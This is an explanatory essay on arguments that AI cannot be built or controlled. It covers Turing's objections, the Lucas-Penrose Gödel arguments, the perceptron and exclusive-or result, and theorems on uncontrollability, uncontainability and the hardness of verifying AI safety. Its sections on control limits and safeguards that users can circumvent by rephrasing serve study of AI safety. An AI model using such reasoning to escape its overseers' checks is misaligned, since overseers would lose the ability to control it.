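# Arguments that AI cannot be built or cannot be controlled: their kinds and how each is tested

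## What is said to be impossible, and on what grounds

An impossibility argument is an argument that something cannot be done, rather than that it is hard, unlikely or not yet done. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to nine such arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, five years before a research proposal introduced the term. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have put forward many more since. Most of the older arguments are about whether people can build a machine with human intellectual abilities. A newer group, which developed alongside research on AI safety, is about whether people could control such a machine.

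### Building and controlling

Arguments that AI cannot be built are usually about either AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, or superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all of them. Authors measure success differently. Turing proposed an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) asks whether cognition is computable, that is, whether some step-by-step procedure can produce it. He discusses an argument by the philosopher John Searle, who accepted that a simulated brain could appear to think but denied that it would really think. Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't show that such a machine would be unable to perform any particular task, so it does not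 count against AGI.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) say that system A controls system B if A can bring about the states of the world it desires by influencing B. They adopt four forms of control from Yampolskiy's earlier work. Under explicit control, the machine carries out orders literally, and under implicit control, it applies common sense to them. Under aligned control, it works out what the person meant to ask for. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the person in the long run. A proof that one of these forms is impossible may not rule out the others.

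People who argue that AI cannot be controlled normally assume that it can be built. Brcic and Yampolskiy, for example, explicitly assume that intelligent behaviour that can achieve its goals is computable. Many who argue that AI cannot be built reject that assumption, so the two kinds of argument do not form a single case against AI.

### What "impossible" can mean

In the strictest sense, something is impossible if it involves a contradiction. Yampolskiy's argument that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence relies on orders that refer to themselves. The simplest is an order to disobey, which no machine can carry out consistently. Perfect explicit control, the literal execution of every order, is therefore logically impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof works only in such degenerate conditions, and that it also rules out explicit control over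 any sufficiently complex agent, including people, and even a person's explicit control over themselves. Employers and armies manage without perfect explicit control, so the proof has little bearing on the kinds of control that people rely on.

Other things involve no contradiction but conflict with the laws of nature. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores replies for every possible conversation up to a fixed length and passes Turing's test by looking them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that the thought experiment requires only that it be logically possible for something without intelligence to pass. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked whether such a machine is physically possible. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and so must the store, but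 space and time can hold and transmit only a limited amount of information. By Shieber's calculation, summarised in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the machine could sustain a conversation for no more than a few seconds.

A task can also be possible in principle but require too much computation to carry out. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), certifying that a general AI is safe can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, even within a bounded environment. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for such problems exists. However, the result concerns the worst case, and the hardest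 instances may be unlike any that an engineer meets.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) moves from this sense of "impossible" to a stronger one. It argues that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, which means, roughly, that one bad input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that a system is safe. From this and several companion results, it concludes that a safety-critical AI system, as traditional engineering understands the term, is a "logical impossibility". Whatever the companion results establish, coNP-completeness does not support that conclusion, because a coNP-complete problem can be solved, though solving it may take longer than anyone can wait.

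Some results rule out only a single method. The parity function returns whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite work in which this function is exponentially difficult for neural networks with one hidden layer (a layer of processing units between input and output). The result does not extend to networks with many layers, the kind developers now build.

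Some arguments deny only that an AI system's safety can be guaranteed. The system could still behave safely in every case it encounters, even if nobody could prove beforehand that it would. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that a 100% guarantee of safety is impossible, partly because proof has limits and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world in which the system acts. They hold that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but leave open how high a probability would be enough.

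The claim that something is not achievable in practice is the weakest kind and the one that later events can most easily undermine. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, called it "an impossible proposition" to demonstrate the reliability of self-driving cars by test-driving them before release. If a car has a fatal accident with probability *p* on each mile, it completes *n* miles without one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American average at the time, that probability must fall to 5%. This requires about 275 million miles without a fatal accident, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the RAND study. In a company statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock put the most autonomous miles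 that any developer had logged at about 1.3 million. By the end of June 2026 the self-driving company Waymo had passed 270 million, about two hundred times as many. It drove those miles in regular service, so the claim about testing before release still stands, but covering that distance took only a decade.

### Logical, structural and empirical grounds

The strength of a conclusion is separate from the grounds for it. An argument rests on logical grounds when its author proves the conclusion from definitions and stated assumptions. Such a conclusion does not become outdated, but the proof may contain an error, or its assumptions may not fit the machine in question.

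Structural grounds concern how a system or its surroundings are arranged, and the conclusion holds only while that arrangement lasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives examples. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, once they have released it. The pace of development can also create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. But a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still withdraw it, and rules binding on every competitor might relieve some of the pressure to hurry.

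The empirical grounds are observed failures, measured trends and known resource limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that users can still sometimes extract harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that current techniques reduce failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Concluding from such evidence that something cannot be done takes a further step. Rapaport examines that step in the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that computers cannot master human conversation. In his reconstruction, they list what a machine would have to do and the methods now known, observe that none of those methods suffices, and conclude that the job is impossible. The conclusion follows only if no other methods can exist. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have reasoned the same way about the motion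 of the planets, because they lacked calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can model such systems accurately enough for engineering. Rapaport doubts that a machine needs to model a brain to match what the brain does. Rapaport also makes a much larger claim, that only a mathematical proof could show that cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. This seems right as far as computability is concerned, but Rapaport deliberately sets physical limits aside. The claim also does not carry over to control, where a failure in practice can do as much harm as a failure in principle.

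Many arguments combine a theorem with a premise of another kind, and a weak premise can undermine the argument even if the theorem is secure. Under the law of requisite variety, from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, a controller's complexity limits how far it can narrow the range of a system's outputs. An argument from this law against controlling AI also has to assume that the overseers will be less complex than the machine. That is a structural premise, which may be true of unaided people but false of people helped by other machines. The mathematical objection that Turing discussed likewise combines a theorem about the limits of machines with an unproved assertion that the human intellect is free of those limits.

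### Programmed and learned systems

A programmed system follows rules that people wrote, while a learned system gets its behaviour from parameters adjusted by training on data. In a neural network these parameters, or weights, are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm alters the weights slightly to improve its performance. Nobody writes the rule that the finished network uses to recognise a face. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's models learn as inscrutable to their developers.

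Turing foresaw much of this. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what went on inside it. It seems paradoxical that learning could change a machine's rules if those rules fully describe how it will react. Turing answered that the underlying rules stay fixed while others, which are only temporarily valid, change, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. A learned system is in this sense still a program, but its programmers wrote the procedure for learning and not the behaviour that resulted.

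An argument's scope depends on the kind of system it assumes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that human skill draws on an unconscious grasp of context that computational methods could not capture. Rapaport concedes that this may have been right about the methods of the time, which followed explicit logical rules, but replies that neural networks have made much progress towards modelling such tacit knowledge. By contrast, arguments that a finite set of examples leaves many generalisations open apply to learned systems but not to programs whose rules a person wrote. An argument that assumes only that the system is a computer program can apply to both. Products often combine a trained model with hand-written checks, so an argument may hold for one component and not for the whole.

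### Turing's list and a survey of theorems

Turing's nine objections all concern building, and he took them up without sorting them by the kind of support they had:

- the theological objection, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul;
- the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences would be too dreadful;
- the mathematical objection, from theorems of logic;
- the argument from consciousness, that a machine would feel nothing;
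- arguments from various disabilities, that a machine will never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream;
- Lady Lovelace's objection, that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do;
- the argument from continuity in the nervous system, which, unlike a digital computer, does not move between separate states;
- the argument from informality of behaviour, that no set of rules covers everything a person should do;
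- the argument from extra-sensory perception, which Turing took seriously because he thought the evidence for telepathy overwhelming.

Only the mathematical objection starts from a theorem. Turing thought that the arguments from disabilities mostly came from experience. People had seen thousands of limited machines and took the limits to be necessary, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that such generalisations can become outdated, since leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the "heads in the sand" objection as an expression of fears, including the fear that machines might come to dominate people. Those fears might be a reason not to build thinking machines, but they are not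 evidence that building them is impossible.

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort their material more systematically. They trace nearly all of it to a mismatch of size, such as finite means for an infinite task, and distinguish five mechanisms. Deduction covers the limits of proof and computation. It includes Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Indistinguishability arises when different inner workings produce the same observations, so more data cannot help. For example, an agent's behaviour alone does not reveal which part of it comes from the agent's preferences and which from its way of planning. Induction fails when limited experience leaves too many models possible, and by the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Trade-offs arise where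 several desirable properties cannot all hold at once, as in Arrow's theorem about voting systems. Intractability means that a solution exists but needs too many resources. Examples include theorems on the efficiency lost when a shallow network must replace a deep one.

A separate axis classifies each result by domain, which is "symbolic" for formal mathematical models and "data" for systems that learn about the world from observation. This distinction is similar to the one between programmed and learned systems, but not identical. Rice's theorem, for example, is classified as symbolic, even though a trained network also runs as a program.

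The survey's table records whether each of 44 named results has a proof. It lists 31 as proved, a few of them with conditions. Another five have proofs that the survey describes as not rigorous. Three of these are the survey's own new results, and the other two, the unpredictability of superhuman AI and the uncontrollability of AI, bear most directly on control. Uncontainability, the claim that nobody can reliably recognise in advance whether a superintelligence will do harm, is listed as proved without qualification. Seven results are listed as having no proof, and the verdict on one is divided.

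The survey collects theorems and conjectured theorems, so it leaves out arguments that rest purely on structural or empirical grounds. Goodhart's law (a measure of success tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it) comes closest to such an argument, and the survey lists it with a "no" in the proof column. The survey does not include commercial pressure to release a model early or a record of users getting around safeguards.

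## The parts of an impossibility proof and how each can fail

Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that impossibility theorems come down to showing that several statements cannot all be true. Physicists call such results no-go theorems and have a long history of misreading them. Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021) analyses what these theorems consist of and what follows from them.

### What a no-go theorem consists of

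A physicist starts with a goal, such as a theory with certain features, and chooses a framework, which may be pure mathematics, an established physical theory or a simplified model. Within it, the physicist makes physical assumptions and expresses them in mathematical structures. By Dardashti's definition, a no-go result occurs when a consequence of these assumptions contradicts either the goal or some background assumptions, which are usually well-supported beliefs about the physical world not used in the derivation.

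The main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967. It concerns symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. External symmetries involve space and time, such as moving an experiment to another place. Internal symmetries involve other properties, such as replacing a neutron with a proton, which responds to the strong nuclear force in the same way. A theory could always include both kinds acting independently, but in the 1960s physicists wanted a single structure that mixed them. They hoped it would explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass and would group particles with different spins into one family. Coleman and Mandula proved that the two kinds must act independently if five conditions hold, one of which is that only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass.

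Most work on the problem stopped, but between 1971 and 1974 three groups of physicists with other aims combined the symmetries in what is now called supersymmetry. Their first papers did not mention the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it, that a structure called a Lie algebra describes the symmetries. The three groups used a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s.

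The 1967 theorem is still valid. A contradiction shows that at least one of the goal, the assumptions, the structures and the framework must be given up, but not which, so people who trust different parts will draw different conclusions. Dardashti therefore recommends treating a new no-go theorem as a guide to what researchers might change. If every change leads to further contradictions or unacceptable consequences, the case for impossibility is stronger. Dardashti names several other theorems that physicists got around, though a few chosen cases cannot show how often this happens. It also happens outside physics. Arrow's theorem applies to rules for combining voters' rankings, and *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) cites work that avoids it by having voters grade the candidates instead.

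### A unit that cannot compute exclusive-or

The best-known case in AI concerns the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. Its core is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For a single unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* to compute it, four conditions must hold:

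| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. By the first condition *t* is not negative, so 2*t* ≥ *t* and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*. The last condition requires the opposite, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) give the same proof in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* and add that a single unit can get at most three of the four cases right.

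A single unit cannot learn exclusive-or because no suitable weights exist, not because of the learning method. Novikoff proved in 1962 that Rosenblatt's rule finds suitable weights for a single unit whenever they exist, after at most (*R*/γ)² mistakes, where *R* is an upper limit on the length of the input vectors and γ is the distance between the dividing line and the nearest example.

Adding one unit is enough to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, places a hidden unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the two inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2. Its total is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly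 one of them is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1, so it switches on only in the second case. A single unit could also compute exclusive-or if it received a suitable third input. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, pragmatic researchers simply added the exclusive-or of the inputs to the list of inputs. Both solutions keep the goal and drop an assumption, either that there is only one unit or that it receives only the two original inputs.

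Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more about perceptrons than the result on exclusive-or. Their perceptron takes a weighted vote among small tests, each of which examines only some of the points in a picture. Two years before their book *Perceptrons*, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) defined the order of a property as the smallest *k* for which a perceptron can recognize the property using tests of at most *k* points each. Exclusive-or has order 2. Convexity has order at most 3, because every non-convex figure contains two points but not their midpoint.

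Parity, which for a picture means whether the number of black points is odd, requires at least one test that examines the whole picture. The proof works because parity depends only on the number of black points, not their positions. The weights can therefore be the same for all tests of the same size, which makes the vote a polynomial in the number of black points. Its degree is at most *k*, the largest number of points any test examines. As the number of black points rises from 0 to *n*, the total number of points in the picture, the answer alternates between even and odd, so the polynomial must change sign *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can change sign at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. For connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, the required *k* also rises without limit as the picture grows. Minsky and Papert also knew that another layer could help, and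 described a two-layer machine that solves parity.

Many readers drew a far broader conclusion. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that people took the book as proof that the neural-network approach to modelling the mind was dead, when the two authors had "demonstrated something much less". He admitted that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. The two had no such general theorem about networks with more layers. They had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which they offered as a research problem for others to explain or reject. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this verdict the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. How much harm the book did is uncertain. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the usual story, that it curbed enthusiasm for perceptrons and their multilayer extensions,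 alongside the two authors' reply in 1988 that work on perceptrons had already slowed for lack of new results.

Researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden units. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, which let them work backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the error. They taught networks exclusive-or hundreds of times and failed only twice, both times because the network settled where no small change of weights would help. Their networks also learned parity in tests on patterns of two to eight digits.

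Papert was unimpressed, because one such network had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn exclusive-or and nobody had a theoretical reason to expect success on toy problems to carry over to realistic ones. The objection was fair in 1988, but later networks have succeeded on realistic problems. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that developers now apply the perceptron's principle of finding weights automatically to networks with billions of parameters.

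### Checks on a proof about AI

The perceptron's history suggests several checks on any proof about AI, including whether the derivation is valid. Anyone can confirm the proof about exclusive-or in a minute, but errors are harder to find in longer proofs, and a valid derivation can still start from a bad premise. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that physicists could not complete quantum mechanics by adding hidden variables, which are properties that the theory leaves out. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of the assumptions was equivalent to the conclusion. Dardashti recounts that two physicists, apparently unaware of Hermann's objection, still called the proof decisive in 1963, and that John Bell did not publish a similar criticism until 1966. In 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim.

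A proof's formal terms may not mean the same thing as the words in its conclusion. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "serial" so loosely that the machines they described belonged "to mythology rather than science". Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar distinguish three questions that people often confuse: whether a network can represent a function, whether it can learn the function from a limited number of examples, and whether anyone can train it in a reasonable time. The theorem on exclusive-or is about representation. A single unit cannot learn a function it cannot represent, but a larger network may be able to represent a function that nobody knows how to teach it.

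A proof can define its terms precisely and still settle a different question from the one that matters. Bell's theorem rules out replacing quantum mechanics with a theory in which causes act only locally. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, points out that the theorem doesn't rule out building a classical device that reproduces the same statistics. Similarly, a proof that nobody can recognise a "safe" program is about safety as its author defines it.

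The perceptron theorem covers one class of machines, and the mistake was to apply it to neural networks in general. Within that class, the theorem holds whether a person chooses the weights or a learning rule finds them. Scope also matters for the result, cited by Brcic and Yampolskiy, that parity is exponentially difficult for networks with one hidden layer. Rumelhart and colleagues solved parity with one hidden layer and only as many hidden units as inputs. If the cited result is about the size of the network, it must apply to a narrower type of network.

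A proof that perfection is impossible may not rule out adequate performance. Getting three cases out of four right is poor for exclusive-or, but many classifiers are useful despite occasional mistakes. Rumelhart and colleagues could not guarantee that training would find a solution, but it nearly always did. A proof about containing an AI typically rules out a test that is right about every possible program, while a developer may need a reliable answer about only one. Checking whether perfection is necessary can also support the argument for impossibility, because a system that nearly always behaves well may not be adequate if a single failure would be catastrophic.

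Some results depend on unlimited time or input. On a picture of fixed size, a perceptron with enough tests can compute any property, including connectedness, though this may take an absurd amount of resources. Minsky and Papert calculated that, with tests of the simplest type, storing the weights for parity would take more information than storing every pattern the machine had to recognise. Their paper also describes a step-by-step procedure that checks whether a figure of *n* points is connected using little more than 2 log₂ *n* squares of working memory, so the resources a task requires can differ greatly between machines.

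Other results concern what can be computed in limited time. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples, so no known method is fast in every case. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that this is a worst-case result, and developers routinely train far larger networks. Testing the theorem that learning human-level cognition is intractable likewise requires asking which cases it covers.

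An argument that rules out something that already exists contains an error, even if nobody has found it yet. For example, an argument that no network of neuron-like units can compute exclusive-or must be wrong, because brains are such networks and people can easily tell whether two binary digits differ. Similarly, a proof that no trained network can generalise beyond its examples must be wrong, because working classifiers do so.

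### Brains as a counterexample

The human brain is the most important existing test case for arguments that AI cannot be built. If brains are physical systems that think, then the laws of nature allow physical systems to think. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers extended this argument to machines through emulation, a simulation close enough to reproduce what the brain does. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI.

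The extension requires a reason to believe that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. One candidate is the physical Church–Turing thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis is that the functions a person could calculate with pen and paper by following fixed rules are exactly those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. The physical version is the same claim about the functions that any physical system can compute just by evolving as it naturally does.

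Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a reason to think that an ordinary computer could in principle compute whatever a brain computes, if brains are physical. As far as physicists know, quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Anyone who argues that human abilities are beyond every possible computer then has to deny either that computers can simulate every physical system or that the brain is wholly physical. Fox finds non-physical influences implausible, because scientists who discovered an event with physical effects would probably classify it as a new kind of physical event.

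This reply to impossibility arguments has limits. Nobody can prove the thesis. Turing described the original as something "between a theorem and a definition", and the physical version also depends on laws of physics that nobody yet fully knows. The thesis also ignores how much computation is needed, so a simulation of a brain might be possible in principle but take far too long to run. The brain's efficiency shows that a physical system can think quickly, but not that a conventional computer can match it or that engineers will discover how. The existence of brains also doesn't refute an argument against one particular method, since that method might fail at something that brains do in another way.

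Brains are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no human brain has abilities of that kind. They also provide little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Employers manage with partial control over their staff, but employers and staff have broadly similar abilities, and an argument against controlling a superintelligence may depend on it being far more able than the people in charge. The physical Church–Turing thesis supports the case for building intelligent machines, but it also limits what they can compute. Fox concludes that, if the thesis is true, even the most intelligent machine cannot compute a function that no Turing machine can compute.

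## Arguments from self-reference

Mathematicians usually prove that no Turing machine can do a certain task by supposing that one can, then building an object that refers to the machine's verdict on that object and does the opposite. This is called a diagonal construction, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. For any such list, Cantor described a sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal. The list therefore doesn't contain this sequence.

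### A program that contradicts its checker

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, give a short example. They call a program well-behaved if it stops on every input. Let A be an AI system that examines programs and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose for now that A itself always stops, and always gives the same answer to the same question. The program G works as follows:

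1. Run A on the code of G.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

If A answers "well-behaved", G never stops, so A is wrong. If A answers "not well-behaved", G stops, so A is wrong. A can avoid a false claim only by answering "don't know", and in that case G stops. Anyone who knows that A never makes false claims can therefore work out that G is well-behaved, but A cannot give that answer without making it false.

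There is a standard way to make G contain its own code. A programmer writes a program that takes any program P as input and uses A to check what P does when given P's own code. When this program is given its own code, it uses A to check its own behavior.

A longer version of the proof allows A to run forever or to answer at random. Instead of running A, the program takes as input a program P and a record of a possible run of A. If the record is genuine and shows A approving P, the program runs P on the same input and returns a different output. Otherwise it stops. Given itself as P and a genuine record of A approving it, the program would have to return an output different from its own, so no such record can exist.

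### Gödel's theorems and Lucas's argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel applied self-reference to proofs. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step. Gödel showed how to write, in the language of arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "This statement is unprovable in the system". If the system proved this statement, the statement would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove it, so the statement is true.

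A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By the first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic has some statement it can neither prove nor refute. By the second, no such system can prove its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove that the first system is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency.

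In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas took this as proof that minds are not machines. He argued that a machine has a limited number of operation types and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce that system's Gödel statement. Lucas held that a person looking at the system from outside can see that the statement is true, so the machine cannot do everything a mind can.

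Adding the missing statement to the machine creates a new machine with a Gödel statement of its own. A machine programmed to keep adding Gödel statements forever also has one, because it still follows a finite rule. Turing had objected that people also make mistakes, and that a person who outdoes a machine in this way has outdone only that one machine. Lucas replied that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. Anyone who believes the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine, and Lucas can then point to something it cannot do.

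The usual reply is that nobody can see that the Gödel statement is true without knowing that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning proves only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and the machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, a person has to establish that the machine is consistent. If the machine is a complete model of that person's mind, this means establishing that their own mind is consistent.

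Lucas reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, so nobody could point to one it cannot prove. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds. But if informal grounds are enough for people, the argument needs a reason why a machine could not use them too. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) points out that mathematicians choose their assumptions by a fallible process that no precise calculus describes, and that Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from doing the same.

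Even if the argument worked, it would leave room for very capable machines. Lucas accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly all respects and fail only on "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". He also allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might get Gödel questions right, but held that it would then no longer count as a machine. His argument therefore cannot show that nobody will build such a system.

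A trained network on an ordinary computer is still a program, so training alone does not put it beyond Gödel's theorems. But if the network makes mistakes and asserts contradictory statements about arithmetic, the corresponding formal system is inconsistent and the theorems do not apply to it. Lucas thought that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to them, and *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) proves a version for systems that can withdraw earlier statements. That version limits only the statements such a system finally settles on.

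### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and drew larger conclusions from it than Lucas had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, these included the claim that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

The 1994 book contains two arguments. In one, Penrose concludes that no "knowably sound" formal system captures human mathematical reasoning (a sound system proves only truths). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, agrees but sees no threat to AI, because a sound system might capture human reasoning without anyone being able to tell that it was sound. Penrose tried to rule this out by arguing that mathematicians could examine the system's axioms and rules individually and see that each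 was valid.

Chalmers replies that a simulated brain or a neural network does not consist of axioms and rules of inference. A result by the logician William Craig lets us construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complex as the network itself. People might be able to check a short list of handwritten rules, but they cannot confirm that a large trained network is sound by reading its weights.

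Penrose's other argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Suppose I am the formal system F and know it. I also know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. The larger system F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F", is then sound too, so I know that its Gödel statement is true. But my reasoning powers are now those of F′, which cannot prove that statement. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. Chalmers notes that, strictly, the argument shows only that I cannot know that I am F. That would still be a strong conclusion, since people could never discover which system they were.

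Chalmers traces the contradiction to the assumption that I know my reasoning is sound. The derivation, which Daryl McCullough suggested, uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G":

1. If I believe G, I believe that I do not believe G, because that is what G means.
2. If I believe G, I also believe that I believe G. My beliefs are then contradictory.
3. I can follow this reasoning, so I know that if my beliefs are consistent, I do not believe G. In other words, if my beliefs are consistent, G is true.
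4. If I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I conclude that G is true. I now believe G, and by step 2 my beliefs are contradictory.

These steps don't assume that I am a machine, so a non-mechanical mind that was certain of its own consistency and could reason about its beliefs in this way would reach the same contradiction. Penrose therefore cannot attribute the contradiction to the assumption that the mind is a formal system.

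### What Gödel's theorems do imply

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. His argument concerns an idealised human mind that has unlimited time and never makes mistakes. If some machine could prove exactly the same mathematical statements as this mind, the machine would be consistent, because all those statements are true. By the first theorem, there would then be a truth that the machine could not prove, and the mind could not prove it either. So either no machine matches the idealised mind, or there are mathematical truths that even this mind can never prove. This is Gödel's disjunction, and both halves may be true. Gödel believed the first half but did not think he could prove it.

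Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, examines the disjunction in EAT, a formal theory of truth, of what machines can prove and of what an idealised mind can prove. The theory's assumptions favour Lucas, since its idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. William Reinhardt showed that the disjunction is a theorem of EAT, and that the idealised mind cannot know of any particular machine that it is that machine. But he also proved that EAT is consistent with the mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that it is even consistent with the mind knowing this. EAT's assumptions therefore allow the mind to know that it is a machine, but not which one.

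Lucas's argument also requires the idealised mind to tell which formal systems are consistent. Koellner illustrates how demanding this is by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. A proof of the hypothesis would settle only this case, but Lucas needs a mind that can settle every case. No machine can do that, so anyone who assumes that the mind can is already assuming what Lucas set out to prove.

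Penrose's later argument needs a richer theory, because it applies the notion of truth to statements that are themselves about truth. Without restrictions, this notion leads to paradoxes such as "This sentence is false". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that the argument seems to use the unrestricted notion, which would make its premises inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that in a theory that avoids the paradoxes, the argument is invalid and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

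Both halves of the disjunction concern an idealised mind that nobody has. Real mathematicians run out of time and make mistakes, so a machine could match them without matching the idealised mind.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every machine. Their theorem is that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer.
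- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof of the simple case uses the program G. If A is accurate, it does not call G well-behaved, and G stops. People who trust A assume it is accurate, so they can prove that G is well-behaved. They have solved a problem that A can never solve, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

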